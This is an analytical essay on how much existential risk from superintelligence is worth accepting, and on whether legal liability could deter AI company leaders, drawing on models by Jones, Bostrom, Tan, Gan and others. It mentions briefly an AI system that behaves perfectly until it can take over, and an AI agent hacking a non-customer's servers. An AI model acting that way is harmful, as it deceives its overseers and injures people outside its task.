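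Economists value a year of life in the United States at around $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If *δ* is 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected loss of life and adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth having. If *δ* is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. In general, it should continue as long as

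*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes *c*.

That value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. With *δ* at 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion (*γ*), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

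With *γ* = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is set at 1, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches ten only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. With *γ* = 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is 4%. With *γ* = 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%.

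The same society could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or none, depending on its risk aversion and on whether the annual risk is 1% or 2%. Jones says he made up both figures for illustration.

In his second model, Jones avoids having to guess by calculating the highest risk worth taking. Society faces this risk only once, when it adopts AI. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and one that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight.

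| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little in the lower rows because, when *γ* is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise well-being past a ceiling. With *γ* = 2, the average American is already at six-sevenths of that ceiling. Reaching it would be worth a 14% risk if incomes otherwise did not grow, but ordinary growth would close much of the gap anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7%.

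This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Someone who risks death to live longer is risking years of life to gain more of them, so the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also doubles lifespans.

If Amodei's 25% were a chance of extinction, then at either of the two higher levels of risk aversion it would be far too high to accept for wealth alone, but just acceptable for wealth and doubled lifespans. On these figures, the case for taking the risk depends much more on his hopes for medicine than on his hopes for the economy. The comparison is rough, since his 25% includes disasters that most people would survive.

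Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With *γ* = 2, infinite wealth and very little discounting of the future, the acceptable risk falls to 3% if lifespans stay the same and rises to 91% if they double. To explain the second result, Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time, so someone who simply adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans. People who don't think that having twice as many people makes a world twice as good can reject this conclusion.

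Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table shows. The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks what it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

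In his central case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Precautions could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

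Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce, and at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds, or roughly $290 billion a year for the United States. Nobody has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk, so these results are better evidence that the right amount is large than they are for any particular figure.

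A leader who thinks AI is worth a 25% risk therefore still has good reason to spend heavily to reduce that risk. He may spend too little, though, because most of the benefit of his precautions goes to other people. Jones writes that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette with everyone's lives, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

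Bostrom was one of the authors of the model of racing teams described earlier, and much of his previous work stressed how much future generations would lose if humanity died out. Here he deliberately considers only people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

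(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. But developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer, at the cost of the people who die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m* is the present death rate and *n* is the death rate after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

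Bostrom's assumption of forty remaining years of life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about a third of that, since 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is roughly 0.8% a year. Most people alive today are fairly young, so fewer would die during a wait of a few years than his model implies. The next table applies his formula to a 25% risk, first with his death rate and then with 1%, which is slightly above the current rate to allow for people aging during the wait.

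| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait, 2.5% death rate | Risk at launch | Best wait, 1% death rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 25% | None | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 19% | 10.8 years | 8% |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3.4% | 4.2 years | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.0% | 1.8 years | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 25% and that research can lower it at a reasonable rate should therefore want to wait for years, even if they care only about people alive today. Launching at once makes sense only if safety research is nearly useless, but Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

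The best wait also depends on what people value. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the basic model is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, but drops to zero if life after AI is also twice as good.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests building such a system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

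*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections in the comments on LessWrong. One reader complained that Bostrom leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a whole, but thinks it may be one part of a better one. He also said that governments in practice spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but a government can heavily favour its present citizens and still care whether anyone comes after them.

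Life expectancy is also an average, so it doesn't show how the benefits are shared. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would pass Bostrom's first test as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years, though hardly anyone would call that a success. Bostrom's later models allow for people valuing each extra year less than the last, which makes the acceptable risk smaller but still large.

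### Three different gambles

The same launch can be a bad bet for humanity and a good one for the person who decides on it. Whoever is doing the sum, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (value without the launch)/(value if the launch succeeds).

The figures in this table are invented, with the value of not launching set at 100 in each case.

| Whose interests count | Value if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
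|---|---|---|
| Humanity, including future generations | 103 | 3% |
| A typical person now alive | 130 | 23% |
| The founder of the company | 200 | 50% |

Humanity gains least from this launch because most of its future could still happen without it, including a safer version of the same technology later. People alive today may not live to see that version, so they have more reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches a similar result. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

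A founder has the same hopes and fears as a typical person, but he also gets wealth, fame and influence if his company succeeds. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch may gain "disproportionate profits and glory", though he leaves this out of his calculations.

For a founder who is already rich, money may be the least important of these rewards. In Jones's first model with *γ* = 2, the average American would accept up to a 1.7% annual risk of death for 10% growth. Someone who consumes a hundred times as much would accept only about 0.014%, because extra money would hardly improve their life. If founders wanted only to consume more, the richest should be the most cautious. Their willingness to go ahead makes more sense if they want things that money can't easily buy, such as a much longer life, a place in history, or a say in what happens to everyone else.

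These private rewards matter even more if rivals would build the technology anyway. Suppose a rival's launch carries a 25% risk. If the founder in the table stands aside, he shares that risk and can expect 75% of 130, or 97.5. If he launches first and succeeds, he gets 200. A founder who cared only about himself would therefore gain by launching even if this raised everyone's risk from 25% to 51%.

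Real founders presumably care about other people too, but the calculation shows that a leader who fears for his own life can still rationally take a much larger risk than the public would want.

### People who did not choose the risk

The patient in Bostrom's analogy decides for himself whether to have the operation, but a few companies would make the decision about superintelligence for everyone. Bostrom's reasoning implies that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, so no single date would suit them all.

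In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that the driver at least asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked very few of the eight billion people his models might endanger. AI offers much more than five minutes, so someone might say yes to AI and no to the driver, but the larger benefit doesn't entitle anyone else to make that choice for them.

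Häggström mentions one precedent, the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists checked beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but recommended further work, and the project went ahead anyway.

He doesn't think doctors' rules about informed consent settle the matter. If every person could veto a project that affected the whole world, no such project would happen, and if some people could not refuse, their consent would mean little. He therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom and Amodei, asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a life of a thousand years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, but he cites no survey.

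Even if a majority agreed to take a risk once, that would not mean they had agreed to take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

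In his September essay, Amodei counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down and agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". That is less than a say in whether companies should build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", which leaves the public little to consent to. He also warns in that essay that government rules can coerce people who doubt the risks and who may turn out to be right. People who take the risks seriously could make the same complaint about the companies.

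### Self-serving belief

A leader may weigh the benefits and risks to humanity in good faith and still reach a conclusion that suits him. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people read the same evidence from a lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000 over a road accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other played the defendant. Both guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus if they were close.

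The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher on average than the defendants' when participants knew their roles before reading the evidence, but the gap was only about $7,000 when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side first seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence, even though they could earn money by being accurate. The participants were predicting an award rather than a physical danger, and they had much less at stake than the head of an AI company.

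Häggström suspects Amodei of this motivated reasoning, and thinks glory and ambition drive him more than money does. The only evidence he offers is the heroic tone of Amodei's writing. If self-interest were distorting Amodei's estimate of the risk, it would probably lower it, but his 25% is unusually high for a chief executive. Self-interest could more easily have inflated his hopes for medicine or his confidence in his own company, which people challenge less often than his risk estimate.

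An outsider also can't tell which of the three gambles a particular leader thinks he is taking. Amodei's account of his father's death would fit if he wanted to help patients everywhere, to live longer himself, or to be the person who brought about the cures. Every founder has a private stake and so a possible selfish motive, but that doesn't show that any of them acts on it. Amodei's 25% is also only an estimate of the risk, so we can't infer from it how much risk he would accept. Two leaders could give the same estimate on stage even if one had a limit of 26% and might stop after one piece of bad news, while the other had a limit of 90% and would carry on through almost anything.

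## The argument that added liability would change nothing

If some leaders would carry on through almost anything, suing their companies may look pointless. The case for that view has four steps:

1. The leader believes that a catastrophe is fairly likely.
2. A catastrophe would cost him more than any damages his company could pay.
3. He goes ahead anyway.
4. So adding damages can't change his decision.

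In the irrelevance argument, the leaders' warnings are a reason to give up on liability, whereas Weil, in *Noema*, cites their 2023 statement on extinction as a reason to impose it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, comes close to arguing that added liability would change nothing. His intuition is that Altman and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash reserves for a major accident. He points out that the usual model of a judgment-proof company includes only the money it has now, and leaves out its future profits and anything it wants besides money. He thinks we should assume that AI leaders are basically rational people who believe that whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity.

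Trout doesn't conclude that liability is useless. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he goes on to argue for compulsory insurance. His question is only about requiring a company to hold $20 billion in reserve. The company would still own that money, so at a 5% return the rule would cost it about $1 billion a year. The largest developers could already lose more than $20 billion in court, so the reserve would barely change the damages they expect to pay. A leader who wouldn't change his plans because of the reserve might still change them if his lawyers expected to lose a $20 billion case.

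Companies do seem to care about damages, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 safety bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) classes that bill as a "liability-first" law.

### After extinction, nobody sues

A simpler objection to liability is that no one can be punished for human extinction. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts this and concludes that any penalty has to apply before the disaster. Weil also accepts the objection and extends it to disasters that would stop the courts from working.

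This is true, but many catastrophes would leave survivors, so it removes only the worst outcomes from a company's expected liability. Tan also argues that the same alignment failure could cause either kind of disaster, and that a developer about to release a model can't tell which kind it is risking.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company's expected liability is $2 billion, all of it for the disaster that leaves survivors. If fixing the flaw costs $1.5 billion, the company fixes it to avoid the larger liability, and this also removes the flaw's risk of extinction. This works only when one precaution prevents both disasters, so liability would do nothing about an AI system that behaved perfectly until it could take over.

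### The risk from one model

The first step of the irrelevance argument doesn't apply to leaders who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Even Amodei's 25% covers the whole industry, whereas a leader approves one model at a time.

When Daniel Filan interviewed Weil for AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan said that many people put the probability of doom above 10%. Weil asked, "From a specific system?" and Filan replied that he probably meant AI development in general.

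AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a project leader who has to decide whether to deploy the largest model yet. She believes that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but sees only a 1% chance that this one is large enough. She values humanity's future a lot, though less than ten times as much as her career. By her own values, the expected loss from deploying is less than a tenth of the value of her career. Calling off the project would be a huge setback, so she deploys the model.

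If cancelling would set her back a fifth of her career, her fear of extinction is less than half of what it would take to stop her. But if deploying the model also carried a 15% chance that a lawsuit would end her career, her fear would only need to outweigh the loss of a twentieth of it for her to cancel. So added liability could deter a leader who is frightened of AI but would otherwise go ahead.

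### What the leader stands to lose

The second step is true if we compare only the two disasters. A ruinous lawsuit might take the leader's company and money, while extinction would also take his life and everyone he loves. But he weighs each loss by how likely it is, and he mostly counts the part that would fall on him.

Weil illustrates this with a company that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. He calls this a bad bet for the world but a good one for the company. Filan mentions in the interview that regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. The table also uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for what the company's leader and shareholders would lose.

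| | The world | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the world ends | $80 quadrillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss at one in a million | $80 billion | $1 million |
| Expected gain | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Result | $30 billion loss | almost $50 billion gain |

For the world, this calculation is fairly close to breaking even. It would break even if a life were valued at $6.25 million, and Weil says that courts tend to value lives somewhat lower than regulators do. The calculation also counts the company's profit as the world's only gain, though customers would benefit too. But it leaves out future generations, whom Weil thinks the law should make developers take into account.

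The company's leader may sincerely fear ending the world, but in this bet his fear counts for only $1 million against a gain of $50 billion. His decision to go ahead shows only that $1 million isn't enough to stop him. A company that had to bear the world's whole expected loss of $80 billion would turn the bet down.

Ordinary damages can't make the company bear that much. If it could pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability for a one-in-a-million disaster would be no more than $500,000, even if someone survived to sue. Weil's example therefore shows that fear deters much less than the second step suggests, but that ordinary damages for the same event would deter even less. Liability is more likely to work for harms that are far more probable and that a company could pay for.

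### Everyone shares the catastrophe, but one company gets sued

Many people who continue may never have weighed the risks this way. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons that someone will destroy the world with or without her, so she may as well have the salary and perhaps some fame. Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations are somewhat overdone, though they say some people at AI companies do call the race inevitable and join in for fun. If someone hasn't weighed the danger, we can't infer from her decision to continue how much having to pay damages would matter to her.

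Some leaders seem to have concluded that they are stuck. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that Hassabis had told him Google DeepMind was in a race it "couldn't pull out of". A leader in that position may be terrified of the outcome and still believe that his own choice won't affect it.

Tan's model of two rivals shows why such fear might not deter anyone. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying the AI, *π* the probability that it is safe, and *D* what each rival loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

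deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Each rival prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Damages don't cancel out, because only the company that deployed the AI has to pay them. If the damages are *P*, going first is better only when *V* is greater than

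[*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*]/*π*.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If no company owed damages, each rival would deploy once winning was worth $125 billion, whether a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If the company that deployed the AI owed $500 billion in damages after a catastrophe, winning would have to be worth $250 billion.

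Damages can therefore influence a decision that fear of a much larger loss does not change, but they may still be far too small. Tan calculates that damages would have to equal the two rivals' combined loss to lead them to the choice that is best for both. If each stood to lose $10 trillion, damages would have to be $20 trillion, which he admits nobody could pay.

Tan has in mind a deposit that a developer would forfeit for releasing an uncertified system, whether or not it did any harm. In his equation, however, the developer pays the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, so it works much more like damages for a disaster people survive. The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system at the same time, which means the replacement argument is one of the model's assumptions. If holding back kept a company safe, as it does for a country deciding whether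 to launch a nuclear first strike, a larger catastrophe would be a stronger deterrent.

### Fear, damages and profit

Tan's result is an extreme case, in which one company's choice makes no difference to the total risk. More generally, two quantities give a leader reason to stop:

- his fear, which is the marginal risk of going ahead multiplied by his loss in a catastrophe
- his expected damages, which are the probability that his own system does harm his company must pay for, multiplied by the amount it could pay

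A developer's expected liability can be larger or smaller than the loss its leader and shareholders already expect from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer expects $50 billion in extra profit from building its next model. Its leader thinks a catastrophe would cost him and his shareholders $2 trillion, but that rivals would build much the same model anyway, so going ahead raises the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. He also thinks there is a 2% chance that his model will cause a disaster that people survive and trace to his company, which would then owe $500 billion, the most it could pay.

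| | Probability | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Damages | 2% | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit from racing | | | $50 billion |

The catastrophe would cost him four times as much as the lawsuit, but the lawsuit counts five times as much in his decision. He still builds the model because the two expected costs total $12 billion, which is less than his profit. He would stop if the profit were $11 billion, or if the chance of having to pay were 10%.

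His decision to go ahead therefore shows that he weighs his fear less heavily than the profit, but not how much less. A shop that takes in $10,000 a month and pays $9,000 in rent stays open, but adding a $2,000 monthly tax would close it, even though the tax is much smaller than the rent. Likewise, damages can stop a leader who went ahead despite a greater fear, if he was already close to stopping. So the fourth step of the irrelevance argument doesn't follow from the other three.

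Liability can also change how a leader builds a model, even if he is determined to build it. Suppose a $3 billion safety programme would halve both of the probabilities in the table. The reduction in risk is worth $1 billion to him, so without liability he wouldn't pay for the programme. With liability, it would also save him $5 billion in expected damages, so he would. Weil has a similar choice in mind when he says that a company unsure of a system's safety should wait six months for better tools to examine it.

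The company pays these damages, so a leader who owns 2% of it bears roughly 2% of them. He also gets only 2% of the profit, so partial ownership reduces his share of both equally. Fame and control are different because he doesn't share them with his shareholders. If he is building AI mainly for a place in history, a lawsuit might have to threaten his position as well as the company's money to slow him down.

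### Tracing harm to its maker

This comparison depends on victims being able to identify the company responsible. LawAI contrasts AI with climate change, where regulators can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but can hardly ever trace a particular injury to a particular emission. With AI, it is much harder to tell how much one company's actions add to the total risk, but the harm should be easier to trace. Weil says a victim won't have to complain about the existence of AI, because a specific system will have injured them. A court can therefore award damages without deciding whether the company raised or lowered the risk to humanity.

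A court also doesn't need to understand exactly how the system failed. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. She also thinks that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve part of the blame when their choices contribute to the harm, which would reduce the developer's share. But Dean Ball points out that plaintiffs have an incentive to sue whoever has the most money, so in practice the developer may pay more than its share.

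Liability loses much of this advantage if every company has to pay for a disaster that one of them causes. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they monitor one another. If five companies split a $500 billion award equally, a company that had dropped out of the race would still owe $100 billion. If staying in the race raises the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it adds $100 million to the company's expected damages, compared with $10 billion when each company pays for its own disasters. Collective liability therefore gives companies little reason to stop, although it gives them good reason to watch their rivals.

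### How much the race is worth

Whether damages could change a real company's decision depends on how much it expects to gain by racing. Nobody has measured this, but two economic models from late 2026 help show which factors matter.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three companies taking AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' stakes. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, which is a third of the damage its extra speed does to the industry. Finishing early also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

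Gan then removes these two incentives separately. The companies control how much of their computing power goes to making AI more capable.

| What changes | Share of computing power | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Finishing early no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

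These companies already stand to lose everything and go ahead anyway, yet making each one count the full danger more than halves the risk, to 33%, even though the prize still goes to only one of them. This counts against the argument that added liability would change nothing. But 33% is still more than five times the risk under a common rule, so the prize alone keeps the companies moving dangerously fast.

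Liability looks more effective when the initial danger is smaller. If full speed carries a 25% risk, Gan's figures imply that making each company account for all the danger it adds would close about four-fifths of the gap between racing and a common rule.

These figures come from an invented scenario. Gan borrowed the 75% from the AI Futures Project and set the importance of the prize so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. He didn't model lawsuits. The second row of the table shows what a perfect system of damages between the companies might achieve. Real courts couldn't collect after most of the catastrophes he has in mind. But the companies in the model count only their own industry's losses, so a law that also made them pay for harm to the public could slow them further.

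*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that fear of a disaster can sometimes be enough to stop companies from racing. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading company advances beyond what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep to a safe pace without any agreement or law. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

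For two companies that are level with each other, keeping pace with safety research is at least as profitable as racing forever when

danger per year ≥ (1 − *g*) × growth in profits from racing,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed. Racing together then pays better until the danger reaches 5% a year, which amounts to a 39% chance of disaster over a decade. Companies that care only about profit can therefore accept a risk that almost anyone else would think outrageous.

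Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. They note that bearing any of society's losses would make it easier for the companies to slow down. If the companies are racing and the danger is just below the level at which they could slow down, even modest liability could make slowing down possible, but if the danger is far below that level, modest liability would change little.

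There is also some experimental evidence that private penalties can fail to deter unsafe choices in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned 1.4 more units of play money per round, whatever the other player did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but winners also faced a private risk of a setback. Many players still chose the unsafe option when this risk was highest.

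The prize probably explains much of this. A race lasted nine rounds on average, so always playing unsafe was worth about 13 extra units, and the prize was nearly eight times that. Losing play money is very different from facing a multi-billion-dollar lawsuit, but real companies may reason similarly. Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups, the most obvious threat to their survival is falling behind, not an unlikely accident.

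### Four kinds of leader

The same liability rule can affect leaders very differently depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is. The next table keeps the earlier illustrative figures of $50 billion in profit from building the model, a $2 trillion loss in a catastrophe and $500 billion in payable damages. The probabilities are each leader's private estimates.

| Leader | Marginal risk of building | Value of his fear | Chance of having to pay | Expected damages | What added liability does |
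|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the risk | 0 | $0 | 0.02% | $100 million | Almost nothing |
| Fears mainly for himself | +2.25 points | $45 billion | 2% | $10 billion | Stops him, unless he can make the model safer |
| Expects to lower the total risk | −10 points | $200 billion in favour of building | 2% | $10 billion | Makes him more careful, but he still builds |
| Exaggerates his fear in public | +0.01 points | $200 million | 0.2% | $1 billion | Makes him somewhat more careful |

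Liability can stop only the second leader, even though the irrelevance argument seems to fit him best. He sincerely expects that going ahead could kill him and goes ahead anyway, but his fear already offsets most of the profit, so added liability can outweigh the rest. This depends on how close he already is to stopping. If his fear offset only $10 billion of the profit, another $10 billion in expected damages would leave him far from stopping.

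The irrelevance argument is right about whether the third leader will build, but for the wrong reason. His fear makes him want to build, because he thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and says Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their work this way. The worse the catastrophe would be, the larger the premium. To stop this leader, expected damages would have to exceed $250 billion, so he would need to think he had at least a 50% chance of owing the full $500 billion.

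Liability can still affect how he builds. Damages depend on what his own model does, not on whether he has made the world safer overall, so he would spend up to $5 billion more on precautions to halve his chance of owing them. Those precautions are especially valuable if he is wrong about being safer than his rivals.

The first leader barely reacts because he thinks he will never have to pay. The first step of the irrelevance argument is also false for the fourth leader, so his expected damages, though small, outweigh his fear.

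### Filan's challenge

The argument so far assumes that each leader acts sensibly on his own beliefs. Filan questioned this assumption. He said Weil's proposal seems to assume that AI companies know roughly how dangerous their systems are and take too much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. But a disaster that ended the world would also be very bad for the company. Filan suggested that if the chance of such a disaster were above 10%, the problem might be "individual irrationality" more than badly aligned incentives.

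The numbers in Weil's example support Filan. The bet is bad for the world if the chance of destruction is above about one in 1.6 million, and bad for the company, which has $1 trillion of its own to lose, if the chance is above 5%. Liability is meant to solve the problem between those two figures, where the bet is good for the company but bad for the world. A leader who took the bet at 25% would be making a mistake unless he had some other reason, such as a much larger prize or the belief that a rival would do worse.

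Weil called this a fair critique. He thought liability would give people at Anthropic, and some at OpenAI and DeepMind, even more reason to be cautious because they accept the arguments about extinction. But he agreed that liability by itself would do little at Meta, where LeCun did not believe in the danger. He said the main problem with such leaders is how they assess the risk, not a lack of reason to care about it.

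Leaders who accept the danger can misjudge it too. Trout distinguishes people who underestimate a risk in general from people who estimate the average correctly but think their own risk is lower. A leader who gives the industry a 25% chance of catastrophe and his own company a 1% chance would fit the second group. Trout adds that people sometimes round very small probabilities down to zero, and that managers who stay only a few years have little reason to prepare for rare accidents. Companies seem to handle such risks better in older industries that have already had a catastrophe, but frontier AI is a young industry.

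Filan also thought that direct rules make most sense if the companies don't know what they are doing and someone else does, and that holding companies liable for the results makes more sense if everyone is equally uncertain or the companies know more. Weil doubted that Congress knew better than the companies. But he admitted that a developer might release a system that looked safe on all the available evidence and then killed everyone. He said no policy short of banning such systems would solve that.

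A less extreme mistake is enough to weaken liability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, but its developer thinks the chance is 0.2%. The developer's expected liability is $1 billion, but it plans for $100 million. It would therefore reject a $300 million precaution that would eliminate the risk, even though it wants to avoid the damages and could afford to pay them. Damages ten times as large would correct for the mistake if the developer could pay $500 billion, but no amount would correct for a leader who thinks the chance is zero.

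## Which harms and which decision-makers liability can still reach

A leader who gives no thought to catastrophe still has to pay for smaller accidents and rarely decides everything alone. Insurers, lenders and directors can make a company act on a risk that its chief executive ignores.

### Three sizes of harm

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two past disasters for scale: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. The largest AI developers could conceivably pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but no company could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic. The table again uses $500 billion as the assumed maximum that a developer and its insurers could pay.

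| Size of harm | Example | What the developer would pay | Effect of ordinary damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within its means | Hacking that costs $10 billion | All of it, if the victims sue and win | Full |
| Beyond its means | A $16 trillion pandemic | About 3% of the loss | No stronger for a worse disaster |
| Beyond any court | Human extinction | Nothing | None, unless the same precaution also prevents smaller harms |

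Companies can pay for larger harms as they grow. In mid-2025 Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive an unexpected $20 billion award, but that it might bankrupt many start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic, then worth about $300 billion and $60 billion, might have had to ask their investors for more money. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at up to $2 trillion, and at that valuation the same award would cost it about 1% of its value. A company's value would fall after a disaster, but Anthropic can clearly pay for much larger harms than it could in mid-2025.

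For harms that a company can pay for, liability matters most when the victims are not its customers. Developers already have a commercial reason to stop chatbots from making things up, because customers notice. But if an AI agent breaks into the servers of someone who isn't a customer, the victim can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Trout similarly thinks companies neglect rare catastrophes because preventing them wins few customers.

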